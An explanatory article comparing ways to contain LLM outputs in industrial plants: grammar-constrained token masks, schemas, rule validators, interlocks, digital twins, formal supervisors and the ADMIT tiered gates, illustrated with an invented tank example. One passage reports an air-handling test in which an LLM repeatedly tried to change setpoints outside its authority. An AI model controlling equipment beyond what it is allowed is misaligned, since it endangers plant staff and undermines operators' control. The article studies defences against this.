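# Containing LLM outputs in industrial control: grammar, schema, rule and model-based checks compared

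## How an LLM's output reaches a machine

Refineries, waterworks, packaging lines and most other industrial plants run under automatic control, in which computers read instruments, compare the readings with targets, and move valves, pumps and motors. In the last few years, engineers have begun to connect large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to this equipment. Some use an LLM to write the programs that industrial controllers run. Others let an LLM propose changes to a running plant. An LLM produces only text, which may be wrong, and a chain of software and hardware has to turn that text into the movement of a valve. Containment is any mechanism that limits which LLM outputs can take effect on a plant. It ranges from a simple filter on the form of a command to an elaborate simulation of what the command would do.

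### The control hierarchy

The lowest level of a plant's control system has sensors, which measure physical quantities such as flow or temperature, and actuators, such as control valves, breakers and motors, which act on the process. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, the sensor sends its measurement to a controller, which calculates a correction using a control algorithm and a target value, called the setpoint. The actuator then applies the correction. This circuit, from sensor to controller to actuator and back through the process, is called a control loop.

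In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs its program over and over in a fixed cycle, the scan. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, a simulated environment for testing PLC programs, write one scan as

(Cₜ₊₁, Yₜ) = Exec(Cₜ, Xₜ; Δt)

where X stands for the inputs from the sensors, Y for the outputs to the actuators, C for whatever the program remembers from one scan to the next, and Δt for the length of the scan. The plant then moves on under the outputs Y, and its new state determines the inputs to the next scan. With the same inputs and the same memory, a correct PLC produces the same outputs. Engineers rely on this property when they test a program before using it.

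Much of the work in a process plant is regulatory control, which means holding a flow, level, pressure or temperature at its setpoint against disturbances. A common method is proportional-integral control. The controller's output is the sum of a fixed starting value, a term proportional to the present error (setpoint minus measurement) and a term that accumulates past error. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant with eight such loops. When they warmed its cooling water by 3 degrees, the pressure controller opened the cooling valve from about 60 to 69 per cent. The pressure in the distillation column strayed by at most 0.011 bar, and nobody had to change a setpoint.

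A regulatory loop gets its setpoint from a supervisory system or from the output of a higher loop. The supervisory system gathers data from many controllers and sends them setpoints and high-level commands. The operator works above this system, watching the process on screens, changing setpoints, and starting and stopping equipment. The operator matters most when something breaks. A regulatory loop cannot respond to a failed duty pump by starting the standby pump, or to a fouling heat exchanger by cutting production. Someone has to read the alarms, guess the cause and act in time. Vyas and Mercangöz propose using an LLM for this work.

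Two kinds of protection limit what a human or an LLM can do from higher levels of the control hierarchy. An interlock is a fixed rule in the control system that blocks or forces an action in a given plant state. For example, it might stop a pump from starting while its suction valve is shut. A safety instrumented system typically has its own sensors, logic and final actuators. According to NIST, its purpose is to bring the plant to a safe state when the process crosses predetermined thresholds. Engineers call this action a trip. Designers traditionally kept the safety system physically and logically separate from the ordinary control system so that a control failure could not disable it, though some newer products let the two systems communicate.

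The plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated has an explicit order of authority. A regulatory controller requests a valve position, and supervisory commands may modify that request, for example by changing a setpoint. Any active protective function then overrides the result, and the equipment delivers whatever it physically can. The LLM works at the supervisory stage and cannot alter the trip thresholds or bypass a trip. Even so, a faulty vent can deliver only a fraction of the flow when the protective layer commands it to open fully.

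### How an LLM generates text

An LLM builds its output one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, drawn from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, describes how each token is chosen. The model processes all the text so far, including the prompt and its own unfinished answer, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

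If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The number T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose the model has written most of a command and must now supply a flow, and only three tokens are plausible: 25 with a score of 3, 60 with a score of 2 and 20 with a score of 0 (the scores are invented). At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 71, 26 and 4 per cent. At 0.5, they are about 88, 12 and 0.2 per cent. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, but even at 0.5 the model chooses a flow of 60 about once in eight attempts.

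The chance of departing from the most likely tokens grows with the length of a message. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, *LLM4PLC*, 2024). If the most likely token has a 99 per cent chance at each of twenty steps, the decoder picks it all twenty times in about 82 per cent of runs. Most departures will be harmless, such as a synonym or a different word order, but in a command to a machine, a single different token can change a number or select a different valve.

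An LLM can give different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes generation at this setting as deterministic in theory. However, computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. LLM services process requests from several users together in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of additions in fast numerical routines depends on the shape of the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a change in the last digit can change which one the decoder takes.

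Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes different outputs for the same prompt mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. An older explanation was that parallel processor cores finish in varying order, which changes the order of the sums. The post reports a test against this explanation, in which a graphics processor repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data and returns identical bits every time. A plant operator has more control over the load when running the model on site than when sending prompts to a shared service, where other customers' requests also affect it.

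Even if the arithmetic were perfectly repeatable, outputs would still vary because the prompt changes, and in a running plant this is probably the larger source of variation. The prompt normally contains the current measurements, equipment positions and modes, and measurements fluctuate from one second to the next. Hydari and Iqbal make the general point that fixing the seed of the random number generator does not stop a database or a clock from changing. Two requests that look the same to an operator will seldom be the same text to the model, so a good answer in yesterday's trial is only weak evidence about today's answer. Containment therefore has to check each new output, unless the output is a finished text that stays unchanged after someone has checked it.

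### Two routes to the plant

That exception is the engineering route, in which the LLM writes a program for a controller, people and tools check it, and an engineer loads it into the PLC. The LLM's variability can't affect the program once its text is final. The PLC then executes the same instructions every scan, and the LLM plays no part in running the plant.

Fakih and colleagues built an early version of this route. An engineer describes the desired behaviour in ordinary language. The LLM drafts a design and then a program in Structured Text, the PLC language that most resembles conventional programming. A compiler checks the program's grammar, and a model checker then searches a mathematical model of the program for behaviour that breaks stated requirements. The program must pass both checks before it is ready to load. If either tool finds a fault, the LLM receives the error message and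 tries again, and an engineer can intervene during the process.

The program still has to allow for the time a physical plant takes to respond. Kim and colleagues give the example of a gripper that must grasp a workpiece before a lift raises it. An LLM-written program commands the gripper to close, waits a fixed interval, and commands the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper is slow, even within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece because the program never checked the sensor that confirms the grasp. An engineer could find this fault before loading the program by testing it against a plant with realistic delays.

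On the run-time route, the LLM proposes setpoints or equipment commands while the plant runs, and software passes on the acceptable ones. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested this on a real PLC-controlled air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command from the LLM had to pass a single code check before it could change a setpoint. In 14 runs, 61 commands reached the check, which refused 25 of them. That share is a poor guide to how often an LLM errs in ordinary service, because the researchers deliberately didn't tell the LLM which setpoint it was allowed to change and let it find out from the refusals. However, most of the refused commands named a setpoint that was off limits for that run, which shows that an LLM with a reasonable goal will try to control equipment outside its authority.

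In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) distinguish design-time from supervisory uses in much the same way. They also describe a class of systems in which the LLM dominates control, but they consider the supervisory role the one that existing theory can support. An LLM takes seconds to minutes to answer, while a fast control loop may act every few milliseconds. In their scheme, the LLM therefore adjusts targets and constraints occasionally, the last accepted values stay in force between its answers, and a conventional controller handles the rest of the control.

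The delay also means that the measurements behind a proposal are out of date by the time it arrives. On the engineering route, a check can take hours and an engineer has time to read the result, but at run time the check for every command has to finish while the answer is still useful.

### A tank and four bad outputs

An invented example shows what can go wrong on the run-time route. A 1,000-litre tank holds 800 litres and drains at a steady 20 litres a minute. The inlet is regulated by a flow controller with the tag FIC-10 (a tag is the control system's name for an instrument or controller). The controller's setpoint can be anywhere from 0 to 60 litres a minute. If the tank reaches 950 litres, the safety instrumented system trips, shutting the inlet and stopping the process until a person resets the system.

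An LLM sends commands to this tank as short messages in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each message contains a tag, a setpoint in litres a minute and the number of minutes to hold it. A sensible message would be `{"tag": "FIC-10", "setpoint": 25, "minutes": 10}`. With this command, the tank gains 5 litres a minute and holds 850 litres after ten minutes.

| Bad output | Text from the LLM | Plant state |
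|---|---|---|
| Broken syntax | `{"tag": "FIC-10", "setpoint": 25, "minutes":` | 800 litres, normal operation |
| Unknown tag | `{"tag": "FIC-12", "setpoint": 25, "minutes": 10}` | 800 litres, normal operation |
| Locked equipment | `{"tag": "FIC-10", "setpoint": 25, "minutes": 10}` | 800 litres, maintenance lock on the inlet |
| Overfill | `{"tag": "FIC-10", "setpoint": 60, "minutes": 10}` | 800 litres, normal operation |

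The message with broken syntax stops halfway, perhaps because the LLM reached its length limit. No program can read it reliably, and a syntax check is enough to reject it. The next message is valid JSON but names a controller, FIC-12, that the plant doesn't have. Comparing the message with the equipment list reveals the error.

The locked-equipment message is identical to the sensible one, but this time a technician is working on the inlet valve and has set a maintenance lock, a flag in the control system that forbids anyone to operate the valve. The tag exists and the setpoint is in range, so only a check that reads the current plant state can find the fault.

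The overfill message names a real controller and an allowed setpoint, and there is no lock on the equipment. It breaks no rule. With 60 litres a minute coming in and 20 going out, the level after t minutes is

L(t) = 800 + (60 − 20)t

and it reaches 950 litres after 150 / 40 = 3.75 minutes, well short of the ten minutes in the command. Without the trip the tank would be full after five. The trip prevents a spill, but it also stops production, and a plant that leans on its last line of defence to correct routine commands has nothing left if that defence fails.

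Lowering the upper limit of the setpoint would be a poor fix, because the safe limit depends on the level, the drain rate and the duration together. From a starting level of 500 litres, the same ten minutes at 60 litres a minute would end at 900 litres without a trip. From 800 litres, a steady flow of 35 litres a minute or more would trip the tank within ten minutes, while any lower flow would be safe for that long. A check therefore has to use a model of the tank to predict the effect of the command. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise warn that the setpoint ranges in their chemical plant define what an operator or an LLM may request, but do not guarantee that the process will stay within safe limits afterwards.

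## What each check asks, what it needs to know and where it sits

The four bad tank messages fail for different reasons, and no single check catches them all. A syntactic check tests whether the LLM's output is well formed, using only the output itself. A semantic check tests whether the plant permits the command at that moment, given its equipment list, rules and current state. A model-based check predicts what the output would cause, using a model of how the plant or program behaves.

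Syntactic, semantic and model-based checks need progressively more information. A syntactic check needs the text and a fixed description of its format, such as a grammar or a schema (a machine-readable description of a message's fields, types and allowed values). A semantic check also needs the equipment list and usually the plant state, meaning the current measurements, equipment positions and modes. A model-based check needs the plant's dynamics as well, which for the tank means its inflow and outflow. Each addition brings a new source of error, because equipment lists go out of date, level sensors drift and drain rates change.

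A check that uses more information doesn't make the simpler ones redundant. A simulation would pass the command to the locked inlet valve, because the command wouldn't harm the tank and the model doesn't include the technician with his hands in the valve.

### Places and fallbacks

A check can sit at five places on the run-time route. The first is the decoding loop, the software that picks the LLM's tokens. Here, a token mask lists the tokens the LLM may emit next and is recomputed at each generation step. The second is the application parser, which receives the finished text and splits it into fields. The third is the gateway, the program that every LLM command must pass through to reach the supervisory system. A rule validator, a deterministic program that accepts or rejects commands by explicit rules, usually sits here, as the single code check did on the Korean air-handling plant. The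 other two places are the PLC, which has interlocks, and the safety instrumented system, which has trips.

Checks lower in the control system are harder to bypass but have less information to use. A command may reach the PLC as only a setpoint value, without the diagnosis that led to it. The PLC applies the same interlocks whether the value came from an LLM or an operator. The safety instrumented system compares measurements with limits and does not use commands.

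On the engineering route, the check comes before anyone loads the program or commits the data. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes a process for railway signalling in which an LLM suggests an edit to the signalling database, a solver tests the rules that the edit affects, and an engineer confirms the result. The solver can catch only violations of rules that someone has written formally.

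The fallback is what happens when a check rejects a command. A token mask needs no fallback for the text it excludes, since the LLM can't produce that text. Most other checks reject the command and let the LLM try again. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that adds the reason for the rejection to the next prompt. After a fixed number of attempts, control passes to an engineered safety fallback. They advise stating the limit, the size of the breach and the actuator concerned. They think this helps the LLM find an acceptable command much faster than a bare refusal would, but they report no performance figures.

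A check can also replace the command. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez put a formal supervisor between an LLM and a simulated four-legged robot. A formal supervisor is derived from a mathematical model and blocks or replaces actions that lead to forbidden states. One of their rules limits the robot to speed 3 on slippery ground, so if the LLM orders speed 5 there, the supervisor substitutes an action that complies, and the robot keeps moving.

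The remaining choices are to hold, which leaves the last accepted setpoints in force, or to escalate to a person. Holding isn't always safe. If the last accepted inlet flow for the tank was zero, the tank will drain from 800 litres to empty in forty minutes. Escalation takes time and only works if somebody is there to answer.

The table lists the main mechanisms. A digital twin is a simulation of the plant that starts from its current state and predicts the effect of a command.

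| Mechanism | Question | Information needed | Usual place | Response to failure | Bad tank outputs it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mask | Well formed? (syntactic) | Text so far; grammar or schema | Decoding loop | Makes the bad text impossible | Unknown tag, if the schema lists the tags |
| Schema check on finished text | Well formed? (syntactic) | Whole text; schema | Application parser | Reject and retry | Broken syntax; unknown tag, if the schema lists the tags |
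| Rule validator | Permitted here and now? (semantic) | Equipment list, rules, plant state | Gateway | Reject and retry, hold or escalate | Unknown tag; locked equipment |
| Interlock | Permitted here and now? (semantic) | Plant state | PLC | Block or force an action | Locked equipment, if the PLC reads the lock |
| Digital twin | What will it cause? (model-based) | Plant state, simulation | Gateway | Reject and retry, hold or replace | Overfill |
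| Formal supervisor | What will it cause? (model-based) | Plant state, mathematical model | Gateway or PLC | Block or replace | Overfill, if the model includes the level |
| Safety trip | Has the process reached a limit? | Its own measurements | Safety instrumented system | Stop the process | Overfill, but only at 950 litres |

The message with broken syntax gets past the token mask if the length limit cut it off. A mask guarantees that every partial output can still be completed into a valid structure, as Ma, Lai and colleagues (2025) state in *PRISM*, a system for generating documents such as car software configurations. Half a tank message meets that condition. The mask can stop the LLM from ending the message early, but it cannot supply the missing half, so the parser has to reject the message.

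The unknown tag, FIC-12, fails at the first check that has the list of tags, whether that list is in the schema or the rule validator. The command to the locked valve passes both syntactic checks and fails at the gateway, where the rule validator reads the lock. If the technician sets the lock a second after that check, only the PLC can refuse the command. The overfill command passes everything except the model-based checks. A digital twin predicts that the level will reach 950 litres after 3.75 minutes. In a plant without a model-based check, only the trip stops the overfill.

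### ADMIT, a published ladder of checks

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, a draft white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, arrange checks on LLM proposals in a fixed order. ADMIT stands for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions. The LLM has to submit an action record, which contains the proposed command along with the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks already made, the LLM's authority, its confidence and a way to recover if the action goes wrong. A program then tests the record against a plant profile, a set of files that describe the equipment, the safety requirements and the operating procedures. There are five tiers that a record must pass:

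- T0, record integrity: the record has all its required fields, and its references match the plant profile.
- T1, evidence and state: the evidence exists, is still current and agrees with the plant state.
- T2, hazard: the record shows enough understanding of the danger to justify the action, or hands the decision upward.
- T3, admissibility: the LLM has the authority for this action, the procedure allows it, and the record meets the conditions for reversing it or recovering from it.
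- T4, physical consequence: the action keeps the plant within its safety limits over a set period. The profile or the evaluator fixes this period, so the LLM cannot shorten it to hide a delayed effect.

A further tier, T5, ranks the records that pass by usefulness, and T6 keeps the audit trail. Neither can rescue a record that failed earlier. For records that pass T0 to T4, the total score is

A = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

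where each s is a score from 0 to 1 for the tier with that number. If the overfill command earned full marks everywhere except at T4, where it earned nothing, the formula alone would give it 0.70. Under the ADMIT rule it gets no score at all, so good evidence and correct paperwork cannot offset a predicted trip. The same rule protects the technician at the locked valve, because a harmless forecast at T4 cannot offset a failure at T3.

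Authority has three levels. At A0 (advisory), the LLM may explain, recommend and suggest escalation, but may not issue an executable command. At A1 (supervised), it may propose bounded corrective actions for a person to approve. At A2 (constrained autonomous), it may propose actions from a predefined set within fixed operating limits, and the gates still apply. The sensible tank command, 25 litres a minute for ten minutes, would therefore fail T3 at A0 if the LLM issued it as an instruction. Authority can be reduced during an incident, for example when sensor data become unreliable, but a request from the LLM cannot raise it. Misra and colleagues include a distillation-column case in which the LLM lacks the authority to act and the correct response is to escalate.

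T0 is mostly a syntactic check, although it also matches references against the equipment list. T1 to T3 are semantic, and T4 is model-based. T1 and T2 fit the semantic category only loosely, because they examine the reasons for a command as well as the command itself. The tank message has no field for reasons, so it would fail T0 as an incomplete action record.

An LLM can easily write reasons that suit its proposal, so T1 is only useful if the evidence comes from somewhere else. Vyas and Mercangöz built the ADMIT tiers into their simulated chemical plant as gates for live proposals. Their software compiled a ledger of measurements, alarms and pump conditions, and the LLM had to cite entries from it. The LLM's own diagnosis did not count as evidence.

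Their version of T4 simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the proposed action. For a variable with an upper limit L and a normal value s₀, the safety margin at value s is

m = (L − s) / (L − s₀)

which is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. T4 rejects a proposal if any variable crosses its limit, or if the smallest margin falls more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action. Suppose the tank's normal level is 800 litres and the inlet is running at 20 litres a minute, so that doing nothing keeps the margin at 1. The sensible command raises the level to 850 litres and lowers the margin to 100/150, or about 0.67. T4 would refuse it, even though the level stays 100 litres below the trip. A threshold that suits one plant can block ordinary operation in another, and choosing it is an engineering judgement.

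Misra and colleagues call the tiers deterministic because the same record, profile and software versions always give the same verdict, but they acknowledge that the judgements in the profile come from people and may be wrong. So far there are two profiles, both from the same project. Vyas and Mercangöz also co-wrote the white paper, so their simulated plant is not an independent test of the design.

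### Other published classifications

The three-way division into syntactic, semantic and model-based checks is an ordering adopted here. Several published schemes come close to it.

The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues describes two kinds of validator, symbolic and simulation-based. A symbolic validator makes a semantic check: it tests whether the named actuators exist and whether the plant can move to the proposed state. It takes almost no time to run, so the LLM can have many attempts. A simulation-based validator takes longer, so the number of attempts has to be small. The software parses each proposal into a fixed structure before validation, so there is no separate syntax validator. According to the tutorial, a slow setpoint change may need monitoring during execution as well as a check beforehand, in case the plant departs from the prediction.

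Ma and colleagues divide constraints into structural, semantic and logical classes. A token mask enforces the structural constraints during generation. Validators check the semantic and logical ones afterwards, and if a check fails, the LLM receives the diagnosis and repairs the text. Despite the similar names, their logical constraints concern matters such as the order of events and resource limits in a document. No part of the scheme predicts how a physical process will respond.

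Du and Chan start with what each system can guarantee. They compare systems on five scales: how far the system relies on the LLM, how strong its verification is, how it handles the network, what role the LLM plays and how fast the system must act. They divide safety mechanisms into four groups: learned controllers designed to be stable, statistical bounds on the LLM's errors, filters that correct commands at run time, and validation against explicit constraints. This approach suits a control engineer who wants to know whether a loop stays stable, but it is less useful for deciding where to catch an unknown tag, because the four groups don't include grammars or schemas.

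Checks can also be sorted by cost and, in a plant, by the delay they add. *VReAct* (2026), a design for LLM agents in general, groups checks by level of specification and splits each level into free and paid checks to measure what the paid judgements add.

### Cases that cross the lines

Numeric ranges are the most common borderline case. A schema can require the setpoint of FIC-10 to lie between 0 and 60. Testing this requires only the text, so it is a syntactic check, even though an engineer took the numbers from the plant. If the upper limit depends on the current level, the check has to read the plant state and becomes semantic. Ma and colleagues instead classify numeric constraints as logical ones, to be tested after generation.

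Wherever the range test sits, a value can pass it and still be wrong for the plant, like the setpoint in the overfill command. Vyas and colleagues give another example, a temperature setpoint that is within range but that the plant cannot reach because the cooling is already at its maximum.

Some decoders can enforce semantic rules. For example, an application could rebuild the schema before every request and leave out the tags of locked equipment, so that the token mask would block those tags during decoding. The schema would reflect the plant state at the time of the request, so the gateway would still have to read the lock again when the answer arrives.

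Other rules are hard to enforce with a mask because they depend on several fields together. A setpoint of 60 is acceptable for three minutes, which would bring the tank to 920 litres, but causes a trip if it lasts ten minutes. The LLM writes the setpoint before the duration, so the mask would have to allow 60 and then use a model of the tank to restrict the minutes. That is feasible for one tank with a one-line equation, but the chemical plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated has 113 variables.

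A rule validator can also contain a prediction. An engineer might write a rule that rejects any command for which

level + (setpoint − 20) × minutes ≥ 950

This is a model-based check, although it looks like any other rule, because it forecasts the level and depends on the drain rate. It fails when the model is wrong. Misra and colleagues likewise allow rule-based checks of consequences at T4. Commercial or research validators may combine several kinds of check. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes one validation step that covers interlocks, operating limits and dynamic feasibility. The classification then applies to each test separately, because each needs different information.

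An LLM judge is a second LLM call that approves or rejects the first one's proposal. Vyas and Mercangöz, who call this method "linguistic review", gave their judge the plant state, the diagnosis and written criteria, including whether the action suited the fault and whether it moved the process towards a protective limit. Those are semantic and model-based questions, but the judge has no explicit rule or plant model that settles them, so it belongs to none of the three families. Vyas and Mercangöz used the same LLM for both calls and warn that the two may make the same mistakes. The judge's verdict is also LLM output, so the application has to check its form too. Misra and colleagues do not use an LLM as the primary judge at any tier from T0 to T4.

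Digital twins and formal supervisors both use models, but they provide different evidence. A twin normally runs one forecast from one starting state over a limited time. For example, a command to hold the tank's inlet at 24 litres a minute for an hour raises the level by 4 litres a minute. A twin that looks 30 minutes ahead predicts 920 litres and no trip, but the tank trips after 37.5 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz say that their twin gives no formal guarantee beyond the period it simulates. Their twin was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, which is not possible with a real plant. The supervisor that Rodríguez and Sánchez built keeps to its written safety rules for every sequence of LLM commands and every environment that its model allows. This guarantee is possible because the model is small and finite. For instance, it reduces the robot's speed to sixteen levels.

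## What grammars, token masks and schemas guarantee

A token mask, like a formal supervisor, comes with a proof that covers every choice the LLM could make. The mask requires only a description of the permitted text, not a model of the plant, so its proof covers only the form of a completed message.

### From grammar to token mask

The description is usually a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building longer pieces of text out of shorter ones. A grammar for the tank's messages could be:

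```
message ::= '{"tag": "' tag '", "setpoint": ' number ', "minutes": ' number '}'
tag     ::= 'FIC-10' | 'NONE'
number  ::= digit | nonzero digit
digit   ::= '0' | nonzero
nonzero ::= '1' | '2' | ... | '9'
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives. The NONE tag, which is added to the earlier format, lets the LLM decline to act. Strings in single quotation marks are terminals, which no rule expands further. The grammar's language, L, is the set of all complete texts that its rules can produce.

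An engine, the software that enforces the grammar, first compiles these rules into a parser. For a context-free grammar, the parser has a finite set of states and a stack that records which constructs are still open, such as brackets waiting to close. Generation then repeats five steps:

1. The engine moves the parser forward over the latest token, so that the parser state matches the text so far.
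2. It finds every token in the vocabulary that can still lead to a complete text in L. This list is the mask.
3. The LLM computes its scores, and the decoder sets the score of every token outside the mask to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The decoder renormalises the rest, dividing each remaining probability by their sum.
5. It samples one token and appends it, or ends the text if it has drawn the special stop token.

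Suppose the text ends at `"setpoint": ` and the LLM gives a probability of 60 per cent to `25`, 30 per cent to `about` and 10 per cent to `60`. The mask removes `about`. The decoder divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7, so `25` rises to 86 per cent and `60` to 14 per cent.

Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, define the mask exactly. If x is the text so far and b(v) is the string of bytes that token v adds, then

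M[v] = 1 if there is some text y for which x b(v) y is in L, and 0 otherwise

M[stop] = 1 if x itself is in L, and 0 otherwise

The ending y may be empty. With p(v) for the LLM's own probability, the decoder samples from

q(v) = p(v) M[v] / Σ p(w) M[w]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token is legal as soon as one valid ending exists, however unlikely the LLM is to write that ending.

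Finding the legal tokens is awkward because an LLM's tokens don't line up with the grammar's terminals. The tag FIC-10 might arrive as three tokens, `FIC`, `-1` and `0`, while the single token `0",` would finish the tag and begin the next terminal. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) splits the text generated so far into a settled part and a remainder whose role may still change. In Python, for example, `ret` could be a variable name, but it becomes the keyword `return` if the next token is `urn`. The parser works out which sequences of terminals can follow the settled part. For each sequence, SynCode uses a precomputed table to look up the tokens that fit after the remainder. The mask allows every token found for at least one sequence.

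Without such preparation, an engine would have to run its parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts that at 128,000 tokens for Llama-3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Its method works out in advance which parser stacks would accept each token and combines the results into one classifier, which produces the whole mask in a single pass over the current stack.

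### What the proof covers

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that if a masked decoder ends a text with the stop token, the text belongs to L. This is because the mask allows a token only if the resulting text can still become valid, and allows the stop token only if the text is already valid. The proof doesn't depend on token probabilities, so it holds for any LLM, temperature and prompt, including a prompt that an attacker has tampered with.

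This guarantee assumes that the engine computes the mask exactly, but some engines approximate it. Ugare and colleagues call an engine sound if it never removes a valid token and complete if it removes every invalid one. Containment depends on completeness, which they prove for SynCode only when the engine looks ahead over more terminals than the longest token has characters. In practice SynCode looks one or two terminals ahead, and Li, Dong and colleagues point out that this lets some invalid tokens through. Alpay and Senturk use "soundness" for the guarantee that finished outputs are valid, so an engineer who reads that an engine is sound has to check which definition the writer is using.

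Two grammars that define the same language give the same guarantee, because Alpay and Senturk show that they produce the same mask at every step. The work per token can still differ a great deal. They compare two grammars for arbitrary strings of the letters a and b. One adds a letter at a time, and an engine can process it with constant work per token. The other joins any two shorter strings, and for an engine that tracks every possible parse, the work per token grows with the square of the length.

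The proof does not cover a text that never reaches the stop token. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* that the guarantee applies to the decoding procedure and ensures neither termination nor correct meaning. Ugare and colleagues examined the syntax errors that remained in Python and Go programs written under their mask and found that the LLM had reached the length limit before stopping.

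The tank message with broken syntax fails in the same way, but an engineer can prevent the cutoff by writing a grammar that bounds the length of every message. The longest message the grammar above allows has 48 characters. Every ordinary token adds at least one character, so a limit of 49 tokens, including the stop token, always leaves room to finish the message, provided the vocabulary has a separate token for each character.

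This remedy fails if any rule is open-ended. If a number can have unlimited digits, the LLM could legally keep adding them forever. JSON also permits any number of spaces between elements, so a schema that fixes the fields and their ranges still doesn't limit the message's length unless the engine fixes the spacing.

The format also determines whether a parser can detect a truncated message. A JSON message ends with a closing brace, so a parser rejects one that has been cut short. Suppose the plant instead used bare lines giving the tag, setpoint and minutes, such as `FIC-10 25 10`. If the limit removed the last character, `FIC-10 25 1` would still parse, and the inlet would run at 25 litres a minute for one minute instead of ten.

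### How masking changes the odds

The grammar doesn't allow the tag FIC-12, so a correct mask prevents the LLM from writing it. What the LLM writes instead depends on how masking redistributes probability among the allowed tokens.

Suppose the LLM has misread a maintenance log and, without a mask, would most likely command FIC-12. At the start of the tag, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the token `FIC-1` and 0.1 to `NONE`, both of which are legal. After `FIC-1`, it assigns 0.99 to `2` and 0.01 to `0`, but only `0` is legal, so the mask forces it. If the rest of the message is always valid, the masked decoder produces a command for FIC-10 in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 0.9 per cent without the mask.

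A fairer way to exclude FIC-12 would be to let the LLM write freely and keep only the valid messages. Among its free outputs, FIC-10 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and NONE has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The remaining 0.891 belongs to FIC-12. The share of FIC-10 among the valid messages is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.083

or 8.3 per cent, and the LLM declines to act in the other 91.7 per cent. The same mask that blocks an invalid tag has reversed the LLM's preference between the two valid ones.

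The general formula uses a function h(x), the probability that the LLM, continuing freely from the text x, ends with a valid text. The probability of the next token v, given that the finished text is valid, is

p(v) h(xv) / h(x)

where xv is the text with v added. Masking leaves out the factor h. Alpay and Senturk prove that the two methods agree at a given step only if h has the same value for every legal token. They also show that the gap, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest h. In the tank example that ratio is 100.

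*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an LLM assigns the same probability to every string of five binary digits. The grammar accepts only 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1, so the LLM should produce 00000 one time in 17. Under a token mask, it produces 00000 half the time, because it picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

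This distortion can hide an error from later checks. A rule validator with an equipment list would have caught FIC-12, but FIC-10 would pass that check. Numbers can go wrong in the same way. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an LLM that would otherwise write "89,000" where the format forbids commas. The mask blocks the comma, and the LLM may continue with 890000. On the tank, if the grammar allows only whole numbers, an LLM that would otherwise write a setpoint of 2.5 litres a minute may write 25, because the mask blocks the decimal point.

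An engineer can therefore have good reason to leave the tag as free text and let a later check reject unknown tags, because the error then shows up in the log. If the engineer does put the tags in the grammar, including an option such as NONE lets the LLM decline to choose a tag, though the example shows that it may not use that option.

### Proposed corrections

Rejection sampling, which means generating freely and discarding invalid texts, gives exactly the right probabilities as long as each attempt is a fresh draw. In the tank example it would take about nine attempts on average, since only 10.9 per cent of free messages are valid. Özgü and colleagues object that the method generally takes too much computation and can't guarantee a valid text within a fixed number of attempts.

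Other methods try to estimate h. ASAp, published in 2024, keeps the mask and reweights the legal tokens using the samples it has drawn so far, so it needs many samples to estimate h closely. Others train a simpler model to imitate the LLM, then calculate the chance of a valid ending exactly for that model. Özgü and colleagues consider such an imitation hard to learn accurately.

SHIM, the correction proposed by Özgü and colleagues, uses information the engine already has. They let the LLM write 1,000 texts freely for each grammar and run the parser over them. At each step they record the parser state, the partly written terminal and the next token, and label the record by whether the whole text turned out valid. A small statistical model learns to predict that label. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each legal token by the model's prediction, γ, and then renormalises.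 In the example with binary strings, the ideal factors are 2/17 for a first digit of 0 and 32/17 for 1, which turn the even split into the correct 1/17 and 16/17. Illegal tokens keep a probability of zero, so the guarantee about form still holds. Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM mainly on small formal grammars. Because it needs training for each grammar, it suits a fixed message format better than one that changes with every request.

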